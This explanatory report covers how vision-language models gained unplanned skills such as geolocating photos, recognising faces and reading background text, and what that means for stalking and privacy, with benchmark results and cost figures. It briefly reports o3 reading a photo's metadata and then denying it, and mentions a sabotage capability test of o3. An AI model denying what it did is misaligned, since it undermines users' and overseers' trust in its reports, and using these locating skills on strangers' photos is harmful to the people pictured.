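# Unplanned perception skills in multimodal AI models and their risks for privacy and surveillance

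## What the models see and why they gain skills nobody trained for

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all rely on models of this kind. The same model can answer a user's questions about a photo of a tax form or a street corner. Older computer vision systems could only sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. A developer chose the list, collected labelled pictures for each category and trained the system on them.

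General training also gave VLMs unplanned skills, which are abilities that developers did not set out to train. VLMs can often work out where a photo was taken from the buildings and plants in it, a task researchers call geolocation. They can also identify some people by their faces, read a letter on a table in the background, and guess the income or health of the people in the picture.

These skills make it harder for people to judge what is safe to share. Many users know that a photo file can carry metadata, such as the time and GPS position, and that an app can remove it. Removing it does little to stop a VLM from inferring where the photo was taken. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude receives no metadata from images, and OpenAI says the same of its own models, so anything these models infer about a place comes from the picture itself.

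### From pixels to an answer

Before the model processes an image, the service shrinks it if it exceeds the model's size limit and cuts it into small square patches (28 pixels a side at Anthropic, 32 at OpenAI). Shrinking can destroy detail, so a sign that a person could read in the original may be illegible in the version the model receives.

An encoder, a neural network with many layers, then turns each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In the first layers, a patch's vector reflects little more than colours and edges. Each later layer adds information from the other patches, until the vectors reflect larger things such as an awning or a church tower.

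The last part is a language model, which has already learned a great deal about the world from text. It receives the image vectors together with the words of the user's question and writes an answer one word at a time. Developers first have to make the two parts work together. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of LLaVA-1.5, a freely available VLM, did this in two stages. They kept a finished encoder unchanged and trained the system on pairs of images and texts until the language model could use the encoder's vectors. They then trained it further on examples of instructions and good answers, so that it would hold a conversation about a picture.

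Because of this design, a VLM can combine information from an image with facts from text. For example, if a photo shows only a street sign in two languages, the encoder supplies the lettering, and the language model supplies the fact, learned from text alone, that few regions use that pair of languages on their signs.

### Why captions teach places, faces and signs

The best-documented case is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 and which is still the encoder in some VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5. To train it, Radford, Kim and colleagues gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the public internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To get a broad mix, they looked for texts that contained any of 500,000 search terms. These included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and the titles of all Wikipedia articles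 above a certain search volume. Popular Wikipedia articles cover many cities, buildings and living people, so the search terms will have brought in pictures of all of these, although nobody set out to collect places or faces.

In each training step, CLIP received a batch of N = 32,768 images and their captions, and had to match each caption to its image. The batch allowed N² possible pairings, a little over a billion. One encoder turned each image into a vector, and a second encoder did the same for each caption. Training adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N false ones.

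Geography, faces and reading were never the goal of training, but learning each of them helped the encoder match pictures to captions with fewer errors. Suppose a batch holds forty pictures of a bridge over a river. Recognising a bridge only narrows the captions down to forty. If one of them mentions Budapest, the encoder needs some grasp of what Budapest looks like to match it reliably. A press photo of a minister usually comes with the minister's name, which rewards linking the face to the name. A caption under a picture of a shop often repeats the words on the sign, which rewards reading them.

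The same pressure exists where a model learns by predicting words. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the developer's report on the model's safety tests at release, GPT-4V first learned to predict the next word in documents, using a large body of text and images, mostly from the web. If an article shows a photo and continues "the old harbour at", a model that recognises the harbour will predict the next word better.

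CLIP's developers discovered some of these skills while working on the model. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford in its contributor list with having "First observed that CLIP was learning to read". OpenAI staff who ran their own photos through the model noticed that it could often tell when a picture came from San Francisco, and sometimes named the neighbourhood. They looked in the network for a unit that represented San Francisco and did not find one, although they found units for wider regions and for famous people. The knowledge was evidently spread over many units in some more complicated way, so inspecting a network part by part is not a reliable way to list what it can do.

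CLIP also learned to recognize some celebrities' faces, although its only training for the task came from image captions. When Radford and colleagues gave it photos of celebrities and a list of 100 names to choose from, it picked the right name 59.2% of the time. With 1,000 names, it was right 43.3% of the time. Commercial face recognition systems did better in 2021.

If these skills come from captions, they should be weak where relevant captions and web images are scarce, and this is roughly what Radford and colleagues saw. CLIP did well on computer-rendered text, which is common online. It reached only 88% accuracy on handwritten digits, worse than a very simple statistical method, and a search of the training data found almost no similar images. It was also poor at counting objects, and could be near chance at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photo, something captions rarely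 mention.

Locatelli and colleagues tested the role of text more directly. They showed photos from around the world to models trained on images alone and models trained on both images and text, and recorded the vectors inside each layer. They then fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from those vectors, and scored it with R², where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position. The image-only models mostly averaged below 0.3, while the larger models trained with text averaged above 0.4, with scores as high as 0.8 on landmarks and street scenes. For photos of signs and other writing, the vectors held usable information about location in the models trained with text, but hardly any in the others.

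In the most telling comparison, two models learned from the same dataset. A model with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that used the captions beat a model with 7 billion that used only the images. The two also differ in training method, which may explain part of the gap, and the image-only models did improve with size. But the captions probably explain a good part of it, because the model that used them was less than a tenth as large.

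### Unplanned skills and unplanned uses

A VLM can threaten privacy even through skills its developers intended, such as reading text. Whatever the origins of this skill in CLIP, developers now deliberately improve it and sell it. OpenAI recommends its most detailed image setting for text recognition and for computer use, in which a model operates software by looking at the screen, and Anthropic offers higher resolution for screenshots and dense documents. But nobody planned some of the uses. A model that reads invoices can also read the prescription label behind somebody in a selfie. Radford and colleagues made the same point about CLIP in 2021, noting that text recognition can make scanned documents searchable, help blind people read a screen, or read licence plates.

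No developer of a general VLM set out to build the ability to locate somebody's home. OpenAI treated geolocation in GPT-4V as a sign of general world knowledge. It thought the skill could help people search for a place but could also endanger people who want to keep their location private. In 2023, though, the model could seldom narrow a location down further than the right city.

Whether a skill was planned affects what a developer can do about it. An unplanned skill can go unnoticed for a long time because developers test mainly for what they expect to find. Radford and colleagues warned that a general model may have many abilities that people discover only by testing for them. A developer will know about a skill it trained on purpose, but cannot remove it without ruining the product for customers who send in invoices.

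### Models that look twice

Until 2025, most VLMs processed an image only once before answering. If shrinking the image had blurred a detail, the model could only guess at it. That changed with OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025. Both were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), they were the company's first models that could crop, enlarge and rotate an image during those steps, and they could combine this with web search.

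The model looks at the whole image, forms a plan, and uses a tool to crop and enlarge a region. The crop comes back as a new image, in which the same number of patches covers a smaller area in finer detail. This recovers detail lost when the full image was shrunk, but not detail the camera never recorded. The model looks again, then answers, crops another region or runs a search on what it has read. On V*, a test of finding small things in large pictures, this approach scored 95.7% without browsing.

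OpenAI has since retired o3, and the method has spread. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a Google model from January 2026 that writes and runs small programs to crop or annotate an image, then inspects the result. Google reports a gain of 5 to 10% on most vision tests. It trained the model to enlarge fine detail without being asked, and Doshi's examples are the serial number on a microchip and a distant street sign. Google intended this skill, and one customer uses it to check building plans, but it works equally well for someone who wants to find out where a stranger lives. At the time, Google was still exploring web search and reverse image search as additional tools for the model.

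Unlike enlarging an image, searching the web gives a model facts it never learned in training, such as the address of a small shop that opened last year. But *Where on Earth* (2025), a test of 13 VLMs with web search, reports that neither searching nor longer reasoning is guaranteed to help when the picture holds few clues. OpenAI also warned that its models could misread an image even after cropping it correctly, and that repeated attempts at the same problem could take different routes, some leading to wrong answers.

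### What a model can do and what it does

A model's capability is the best it can do at a task, while its propensity is what it actually does when a user asks, after safety training. The two can differ widely because developers train models further to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini contains a clear example from outside vision. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, instructed o3 to sabotage another AI model and measured how well it did. The test did not show whether o3 would attempt sabotage unasked, and OpenAI explained this difference in its summary.

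With images, people usually make the opposite mistake and take a refusal for an inability. OpenAI tested GPT-4V on person identification (giving the name of someone in an image) by measuring how often the model refused and how often it chose the right name out of five. After refusal training, it refused more than 98% of the time and its accuracy fell to 0%. This is little evidence about capability, because a model that declines to answer scores zero on accuracy whether or not its network still links the face to the name. Anthropic's wording is similarly ambiguous. It tells developers that Claude "cannot be used to name people" and refuses to do so, which describes policy and behaviour.

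The measurements by Locatelli and colleagues suggest how a model can have a capability it doesn't use. When they gave Google's VLM Gemma 3 photos without a question, the information about location faded in the later layers. Much more of it survived when they added a question about the coordinates. In Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, the question raised the score on landmarks to 0.88. The same model can therefore provide a lot of information about a photo's location or very little, depending on the question, so a tester who asks the wrong one will underrate the skill.

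### When a photo leaves its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a test, contextual integrity, that offers one way to judge when using such a skill is wrong. Under this test, a flow of information is proper or improper according to the norms of the setting it came from. The common view that privacy protects secrets fits photos badly, because most of what a VLM extracts from them was in plain view.

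Suppose a woman sends her sister a picture of her new kitchen, with a bit of the street visible through the window and an envelope on the counter. The sister knows the address. Later a friend of the sister reposts the picture, and a stranger asks a VLM where the flat is. The stranger sees nothing in the picture that the sister couldn't see, but the norms of a family chat allow an address to pass between sisters, not to a stranger. By the same test, the woman does nothing wrong if she uses a VLM years later to work out which of her old flats an unlabelled photo shows. Both cases use the same capability, which is a large part of why developers find it hard to set limits on it.

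As the kitchen example hints, the sensitive fact may not be in any single detail. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a photo showing a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and an unusual treatment device. Each detail is fairly harmless alone, but together they may narrow the possibilities to a handful of patients, and an appointment list could then identify the patient. To see the risk, the person posting the photo has to foresee how the details combine, and VLMs are not yet good at this either. Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested eight models and found that the leading ones told severe cases from mild ones but underestimated the risk from combined details. This result should be treated with some caution because two AI models labelled the 6,736 images and people checked only 65 of them. For combined details, agreement between the models and the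 human checkers was below 60%.

### The argument from lower cost

Investigators and hobbyists have long worked out locations from photos, and anybody can read an envelope with a magnifying glass. Most photos were safe only because this took time and skill, and hardly anybody would make that effort for a picture of a stranger's kitchen.

Current prices show how far that protection has shrunk. Reading a thousand images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels costs about $1.30 on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and reading a thousand much larger images costs about $19 on the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for a leading 2026 model, lists $10 per million input tokens, the units in which the company bills text and images, or a little over one cent for a picture of about a million pixels. These figures cover only the reading of the image. Output costs five times as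 much per token on GPT-6 Astra, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning would add ten cents, and some tools carry their own fees. Even so, a person who spent one minute on each photo would need almost 17 hours for a thousand, while one request to OpenAI's service can hold up to 1,500 images.

Scale also changes how accurate a tool has to be. If a model can place only one photo in twenty precisely enough to matter, it probably won't help somebody looking for one particular person. But a burglar looking for any empty house can run a thousand holiday photos through it and get about fifty usable locations. For somebody pursuing one person, the more important change is that a chat window requires no expertise. A determined stalker could always have hired or become an expert, but most people who would like to find an ex-partner have done neither.

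Radford and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2021. They expected CLIP to have little appeal for common surveillance tasks such as face recognition, because better specialised systems already existed. They worried more about niche uses for which nobody had built a system, since a general model needs no new training data and so lowers the skill required. In their tests on security camera footage, CLIP picked the right description of a scene 91.8% of the time, but only 51.1% when the options included a near miss such as a car of the wrong colour, and it was close to chance at spotting small details. Newer models can crop and enlarge small details, so the weak results of 2021 are a poor guide to the risk in 2026. The argument that general models lower the skill required for surveillance has become stronger.

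Beneficial uses also grow when these skills become easier to get. By September 2023, about 16,000 blind and low-vision people were testing Be My AI, an app built on GPT-4V, and asking it for about 25,000 descriptions of their surroundings a day. Sighted volunteers could in principle have given all of those descriptions, just as an expert could have located all of those photos. Many of the testers wanted the app to describe the faces of people they met.

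## Working out where a photo was taken

### One photo, from clues to a guess

In April 2025, as examples of OpenAI's new o3 model locating photos spread online, the programmer Simon Willison tried it on a picture taken from an outdoor table at a bar near his home in El Granada, a small town on the California coast. Its few identifying features were a bit of road, a plain house with a white picket fence, two parked vehicles, some orange flowers and a line of hills under a grey sky. *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) gives the reasoning that o3 wrote out over almost seven minutes.

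o3 first wrote, mistakenly, that it could not see images and would have to rely on metadata. It then described the scene and listed clues, including olive trees, California poppies, pastel houses and the hills. From these it considered candidate regions and proposed the Central Coast of California, perhaps Cambria or Morro Bay. No single clue identified the area. Olive trees grow around the Mediterranean, and gardeners plant California poppies in many countries, but few places have both next to low beach cottages with green hills behind.

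Next, o3 noted a licence plate that it could not read. It ran a short program to crop the area around the plate and viewed the result as a new image. The original file measured 3,456 by 4,608 pixels, probably far more than the model had first received, so the crop, about a twentieth of the picture, could restore detail lost in shrinking. o3 concluded that the plate followed California's standard design, with red characters on white. The conclusion may well be right, but the reason is slightly wrong, because the number on the standard plate is dark blue and only the state's name is red. o3 went on cropping and comparing, 25 times in all. The photo contained no legible name, so there was little to search for on the web.

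The model's final answer was Cambria, which was about 200 miles off. Its next guess, the area of Half Moon Bay and El Granada, was right.

Cropping helped less than the length of the process suggests. o3's guess before any cropping was already the Central Coast. The plate increased its confidence in the state but could not distinguish between two California towns. Willison thought a closer look at the plate was useful but doubted the photo needed 25 crops. He also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not enlarge parts of an image. Its answer, a small or mid-sized coastal town in California, was vaguer but correct. Cropping probably matters more when the blurred detail is a street sign or a shop name.

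The clues in Willison's photo were fairly typical. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 596 answers in which o3, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right metropolitan area for a photo of somebody's home. They used another model to sort the clues mentioned in these answers into 102 kinds. Architecture, vegetation and light were among the ten most common. So were licence plates, street signs and rubbish collection equipment, which few people think of when they check a photo for private details.

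### Measuring how far off a guess is

Researchers measure the error as the great-circle distance, the shortest path over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location. With latitudes φ and longitudes λ in radians and an Earth radius r of 6,371 km, the distance is

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

For Cambria and El Granada this gives about 250 km. Willison's 200 miles is closer to the distance by road.

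A few guesses on the wrong continent can dominate a test's average error. Many researchers therefore also report the share of guesses that fall within fixed distances of the true location, usually 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which roughly correspond to street, city, region, country and continent. The Cambria guess counts as a miss at 200 km and a hit at 750 km.

Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Mission* (2025), reported all five shares for several systems on 20,000 outdoor images from around the world. The systems included GPT-4o, a general model that they instructed to reason step by step, and ETHAN, a VLM that they had trained further on 30,000 Street View images with known positions and written explanations of the clues. Because ETHAN was trained to locate photos, the comparison gives an idea of what deliberate training can add to an unplanned skill.

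| Guess within | Roughly the right | GPT-4o | ETHAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | street | 18.2% | 28.7% |
| 25 km | city | 47.6% | 59.2% |
| 200 km | region | 84.1% | 91.4% |
| 750 km | country | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| 2,500 km | continent | 99.1% | 99.3% |

These figures need some caution because they conflict with the average error of 499 km that Liu and colleagues report for ETHAN. Based on the shares in the table, the average error would be no more than about 340 km even if every guess were as far off as its distance band allows, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong. On 1,000 outdoor photos that did not come from Street View, the share of ETHAN's guesses within 1 km of the true location fell to 14.7%.

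The risk of stalking or burglary depends mainly on how often a model locates photos very precisely. Average and median errors can both be misleading here. Suppose a model finds the exact house in 40 photos out of 100 and picks the wrong continent for the other 60. The median error is then several thousand kilometres, which makes the model look harmless, although it has found 40 homes.

A median can also make a model look better than it is. In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) let models explore 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 km, but it named the right city only 50.1% of the time. All the locations lay within two miles of a city's central coordinates, so a model that recognises the city can hardly be off by more than a few kilometres. Its median error therefore drops sharply once it names the right city about half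 the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini recognised fewer cities, but its average error, 900 km, was smaller than Gemini's.

Unanswered questions also distort the median error. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o had a median error of 400 metres, by far the lowest of all the models, but it gave a usable answer for only 13% of the photos. Across all the photos, it came within about half a kilometre 6% of the time, no better than untrained people.

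### From social media posts to private homes

A model's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of photo. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photos without metadata. Two sets came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, one imitated social media posts, and one was a sample of 500 street views from a worldwide collection. GPT-4.1 placed 61% of the images resembling social media posts within 1 km of their true location, compared with 23.2% and 19.1% for the two Flickr sets. It placed only 11.6% of the street views within 100 km, the much looser limit used for that set.

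Part of the gap comes from text in the images. About 85% of the images in the social media set contain text, and the name of a shop or station can identify the location at once. But text probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested ten models from April 2025 on KoreaGEO, a benchmark of 1,080 street views from South Korea. The models came within 20 km for 35% of the images with text and 28% of those without, a fairly modest difference. Another reason may be that people mostly photograph places that others have photographed too, so the web has many captioned pictures of them. A random point on the world's roads has usually never been photographed for its own sake.

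The 61% is also less exact than it looks. The set holds 1,000 images, but all 25 models' scores on it are whole percentages, which would be extremely unlikely if every image had been used. Grainge and colleagues may have used only about a hundred. If so, GPT-4.1 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 60%, by a single photo.

Social media posts and pictures of random roads are not good substitutes for pictures of somebody's home. Luo and colleagues took 500 photos in six areas of California and sorted them into three levels of risk. Level 1 photos show an identifiable person in a public place, level 2 photos show a home or its immediate surroundings without a person, and level 3 photos show both a person and a home or its surroundings. The researchers posed for more than 100 of the scenes themselves. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location,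 the radius within which Californian law treats a person's location as sensitive information.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within that radius for 19.7% of the photos, GPT-5 for 17.4% and o3 for 14.7%. With three guesses instead of one, GPT-5 reached 22.0%. Homes were harder to locate than public places. On average, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points from level 1 to level 2, and by almost 3 more at level 3. It was lowest, at 3.5%, for photos whose location clues appeared only in reflections, for example in the side of a car. Luo and colleagues included these photos because a stalker in Japan had found a singer's address from reflections in her eyes.

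Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Korea. Tourist sights were the easiest to locate to within 1 km, while residential areas and natural landscapes were the hardest, because so many of them look alike. This gives people at home limited protection. A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which in a suburb can include many hundreds of houses. But somebody who already has a picture of the front door can search the area for it.

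The table compares the share of precise hits across these tests, all with models released by the end of 2025.

| Photos | Model | Within 1 km | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like social media posts | GPT-4.1 | 61% | Grainge and colleagues |
| Flickr, 3,000 images | GPT-4.1 | 19.1% | Grainge and colleagues |
| People and homes in California | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% (within 564 m) | Luo and colleagues |
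| Outdoor scenes worldwide | GPT-4o | 18.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| Korean street views | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | Wang and colleagues |

Apart from the first row, the results are surprisingly close given how much the photos differ. A good general model of 2025 had about a one in six chance of placing an ordinary picture with no special clues to within a kilometre. Someone with twenty photos from the same account has much better odds, unless the photos all lack clues for the same reason.

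The campaign group Privacy International has also demonstrated the skill with modern VLMs, and its *Nowhere to Hide?* lists tracking, gendered threats and commercial misuse among the risks. Commercial misuse needs far less precision than stalking does. Locating a photo to within 25 km is enough for an advertiser who wants to know which city or kind of resort a customer visits. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models did this two to three times as often as they located photos more precisely.

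### Against people and older tools

Whether these scores are good depends on who would otherwise do the work. Luo and colleagues gave their photos to 268 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with no geolocation experience. The workers could search the web, and they placed 6.0% of the photos within 564 metres of the correct location, about a third of GPT-5's rate.

Models differ in how often they answer as well as in how accurately, so Luo and colleagues also combined the two in one score, measured in bits. Each bit halves the area in which the photographer could be. To calculate the score, they divide the Earth's land area by π · d₅₀ · d̄, where d₅₀ is the median error and d̄ the average error, and take the logarithm to base 2. They multiply this by the share of photos that received a usable answer and add a small term, at most one bit, for the information in whether an answer came at all. GPT-5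 scored 16.3 bits per photo and the untrained people 13.1. The difference of 3.2 bits means that GPT-5 narrowed the location to an area about one ninth the size.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a much wider gap. Six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience had a median error of 996 km and named the right city 7.1% of the time, against 50.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. The test locations were spread over the whole world, and a model's broad knowledge helps most with that kind of range. The volunteers' results varied widely, so the comparison supports the claim that models beat casual players but is weak evidence of how large the lead is.

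Practised players are better. In the online game GeoGuessr, players start somewhere in Street View and mark their guess on a map. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score falls with distance, roughly as 5,000 · e^(−d/1,492) with d in kilometres. Liu and colleagues entered ETHAN in 41 rounds against randomly assigned opponents. It won 35 of them (85.4%), averaging 4,551 points against 4,120. A random opponent may be anything from a beginner to an expert, and ETHAN had trained on the same kind of imagery the game uses.

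Professional investigators have for years had other tools, such as reverse image search, which finds pictures on the web that resemble a photo. The user can often tell the place from these matches. In June 2025 Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists that often verifies photos, compared 20 models with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, on 25 travel photos. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, and the rest did worse. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* notes that o4-mini-high did best. Bellingcat repeated the test two months later because new models had come out.

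With only 25 photos, small differences mean little. Still, an older tool did nearly as well on well-photographed places, which weakens the claim that VLMs suddenly made travel photos traceable. This is weaker evidence about pictures of ordinary streets, for which the web may hold no similar photo. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted, Bellingcat's founder Eliot Higgins said the models had improved dramatically since 2023. He compared them to an electric whisk that does the same job faster than a hand whisk, and added that somebody still has to check the result.

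### The models of 2026

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang et al., November 2026) reports results for 23 VLMs, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The models worked as agents in an offline copy of Street View, where they could turn the camera, zoom and move along the road for up to 40 steps. For 42 of the locations, Mao and colleagues also had the guesses of finalists in the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr world championships.

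Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the models on these rounds, averaging 4,352 points, the score for a guess 207 km off. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or about 70 km. Each side had advantages in this comparison. The models could take many steps while the finalists had one minute per round, but the finalists had a map to click on, and counting only the better of the two raises the human average. When Mao and colleagues removed the option to walk, Opus 4.8 improved to 4,646 points, or about 110 km. Most models also scored higher, mainly because they no longer used up their steps on walking.

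A single viewpoint was therefore enough, and in half of its rounds without walking, Opus 4.8 looked at less than a third of the full sphere around the camera. When Mao and colleagues cut off the top or bottom half of every view, Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. Cropping a photo before posting it probably gives little protection against the best models. However, an agent that can turn around sees more than a single snapshot shows, so these scores do not carry over directly to ordinary photos.

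The models were far better at identifying countries than streets. The five that did best at naming places got the country right in 82 to 89% of cases and the street in 27 to 45%. Only 11 questions asked for a street, so those percentages represent three to five correct answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, and all these figures probably understate what the best models can do in December 2026.

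Many low scores in this test came from models that did not answer. Across all 23 models, almost 46% of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because a model ran out of steps or replied that it did not know. Claude Fable 5 averaged 2,821 points, partly because it reached the step limit in 15 of 42 rounds. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points on a second set of 80 locations, but 4,324 on the ones it answered. It may have answered only the easy ones, so the higher figure may overstate its skill, but it shows that a model with a very low average can still locate some places well.

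Grainge and colleagues encountered the same problem in 2025. o3 gave no usable answer in 33% of cases but still named 41.3% of cities correctly, more than any other model. o4-mini gave no usable answer in 61% of cases, largely because it refused.

### Why guesses go wrong

Models do worst in places that few people photograph. In the Korean tests, they came within 20 km of the right location for 37.4% of the urban scenes and 13.6% of the rural ones. They also guessed Seoul for many photos from medium-sized cities.

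Wang and colleagues measured this pull with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of guesses that name city i. A model that always answered "Seoul" would score 0, and the score rises as the guesses spread over more cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.06, equivalent to dividing its guesses evenly among 33 cities. Qwen2-VL-72B, a Chinese model, scored 1.91, equivalent to fewer than four cities.

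The bias is partly a sensible guessing habit used in the wrong setting. If most of the Korean street scenes in a model's training data come from Seoul, then Seoul is the best guess for a street with no other clue. Only a quarter of KoreaGEO's photos came from Seoul, so guessing Seoul lowered scores. The privacy effect is that a person in a large city is easier to find than a person in a village, and a model is more likely to give a wrong location for the village than to give none. Mukherjee and colleagues also report a strong bias between developed and developing regions, in a test that covered 46 cities in developed regions and 54 in developing ones.

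Some scenes defeat the models wherever they are. Liu and colleagues describe several of ETHAN's failures:

- Fog in San Francisco's Golden Gate Park hid the buildings and signs, and ETHAN guessed a rural area 100 km away.
- It placed one stretch of the Nevada desert in Arizona and another in Mongolia.
- It put a street of uniform houses in Tokyo in a district 30 km away.
- A new park in New York, which opened after ETHAN's training data were collected, led to an error of 80 km.

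Human players make most of these mistakes too, but the last one is more typical of a model, since a person who lives nearby would know about the park.

A wrong guess is often as detailed as a right one. When Willison gave his photo to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it named the patio of a restaurant in Cayucos, a town near Cambria. The answer contained no sign that it was wrong. If someone uses an answer like this to look for a person, they can harm a stranger who lives at the address.

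Examining a photo for longer does not reliably correct a wrong early guess. Mukherjee and colleagues asked the models for a new guess after every step. The average error stopped falling after about the fifth step and sometimes rose again, and removing the step limit did not meaningfully improve the results. The models tended to stick with an early guess and had trouble recovering when it was wrong. o3 may have done something similar with Willison's photo, since it mentioned Cambria in its first description and kept that answer through 25 crops.

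Web search also has mixed effects, as *Where on Earth* reported in 2025. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, it improved 7 of 13 models on the championship rounds but only 4 on the other locations. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 almost doubled its championship score, because it rarely declined to guess when it could search. Gemini 3.5 Flash used its steps on searching and scored zero in all 42 rounds.

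A clue can also be false. A restaurant may copy the look of another country, and somebody could put up a misleading sign on purpose. The closest evidence on the effect of false clues comes from Liu and colleagues, who took 2,500 images that ETHAN had placed correctly and altered features it had relied on, such as the colour of plants or the design of a road. Its street-level accuracy fell by about three quarters. A computer had calculated these small changes to mislead the model, so similar changes are also a possible defence for people who post photos. The experiment gives little guidance on how easily a person could fool a model with a real object in the scene.

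### Help from outside the picture

People usually post photos with text. Wang and colleagues had o3 write two Korean captions for each of their street views, one vaguely describing an everyday activity and one mentioning the place or something near it, like a social media check-in. The vague captions made little difference and misled some models. With the revealing captions, the share of images that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed within 1 km of the correct location rose from 15.9% to 56.5%. For LLaMA-3.2-90B, a weaker model from Meta, the share placed within 20 km rose from 28% to 83%.

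As expected, captions that gave away the place helped models find it. They also considerably narrowed the gap between strong and weak models. The results show that a photo that is safe on its own can become unsafe when combined with the text around it. For example, a mention of "the new bakery opposite our flat" may reveal more about the location than the picture of bread posted with it.

A test can also overstate the skill if its images were in the model's training data. Many benchmark photos were on the public web for years, often with their locations, so a model may have memorized an answer instead of working it out. Broadcasters had shown the championship rounds to the public, so Mao and colleagues compared the models' scores on those rounds with their scores on 80 locations the team chose itself. The models ranked almost identically on both sets, and 19 of the 23 did better on the new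 locations, so the team found no sign that memorization had helped. The check cannot rule out that the models were trained on Street View images of the locations in both sets. Luo and colleagues reduced the risk further by taking their own photos.

The service can also give the model a hint about the user's location. Willison had turned off ChatGPT's memory before his test so that o3 would not use facts from his earlier conversations. He learned only afterwards that o3 also had access to his rough location, Half Moon Bay, which is right next to El Granada. This may explain why its second guess was the correct town. Google's Gemini app, by contrast, disclosed that it was using his current location. When Willison sent the same photo to Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's interface for developers, he got the wrong answer about Cayucos.

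Metadata may also help a model locate a photo. OpenAI's models receive no metadata with an image, but they can run a program that opens the original file. A reader of Willison's article reported that o3 had read the metadata this way and then denied it, and in Willison's own test such a program read the file's full dimensions. Willison is probably right that o3 did not use his photo's GPS coordinates, because those coordinates would have given it no reason to choose Cambria. To test the skill without such help, he took screenshots of photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, which removed the metadata. Both places were thousands of miles from his home, and o3 still gave convincing answers.

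## Reading background text and screens

A legible sign can reveal a photo's location, but other background text exposes people more directly. A parcel label shows a name and address, and a medicine bottle's label shows a name and a drug. A VLM can read such text only if the letters are still large enough after the service resizes the image.

### How many pixels a letter keeps

In a photo 4,032 pixels wide, a common size for phone cameras, a British number plate that fills 2% of the width is about 81 pixels wide, or 11.5 pixels for each of its seven characters. A real plate is 52 cm wide, so the view would be 26 metres across. If the service scales the photo down to 1,568 pixels wide, the plate shrinks to about 31 pixels, or 4.5 per character. Anthropic's patches are 28 pixels wide, so all seven characters fit in little more than the width of one patch.

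The 1,568-pixel figure is Anthropic's stated limit for the long side of an image on its older models. Those models also accept at most 1,568 patches, and an ordinary photo reaches the patch limit first, so it shrinks further. Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out the scaling rules of several services in *Know When to Zoom* and checked them against the token counts the services reported. The table applies these rules to the plate in the example.

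| Service and setting | Width of the photo on arrival | Plate | Each character |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | 4,032 px | 81 px | 11.5 px |
| Anthropic, newer models | 2,212 px | 44 px | 6.3 px |
| OpenAI, "high" setting | 1,824 px | 36 px | 5.2 px |
| Anthropic, older models | 1,270 px | 25 px | 3.6 px |

Cropping before scaling preserves the detail. A crop 800 pixels wide around the plate is below all of these limits, so the plate keeps its 81 pixels. Models that crop images as they reason can do this themselves, but only if they have the original file, because cropping a scaled copy can't recover the lost detail.

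Vohra and Xu tested how small the text in an image could be for seven models to still read it. Each image showed a random code of five letters and digits in black on a white label, circled in red so the model did not have to search for it. On the smallest images, every model could read half of the codes at a letter height of 6 pixels or less. On images 8,000 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12 pixels tall in the original, which scaling reduced to about 3 pixels. Across all image sizes, the two Claude models needed letters roughly 3 to 5 pixels tall after scaling.

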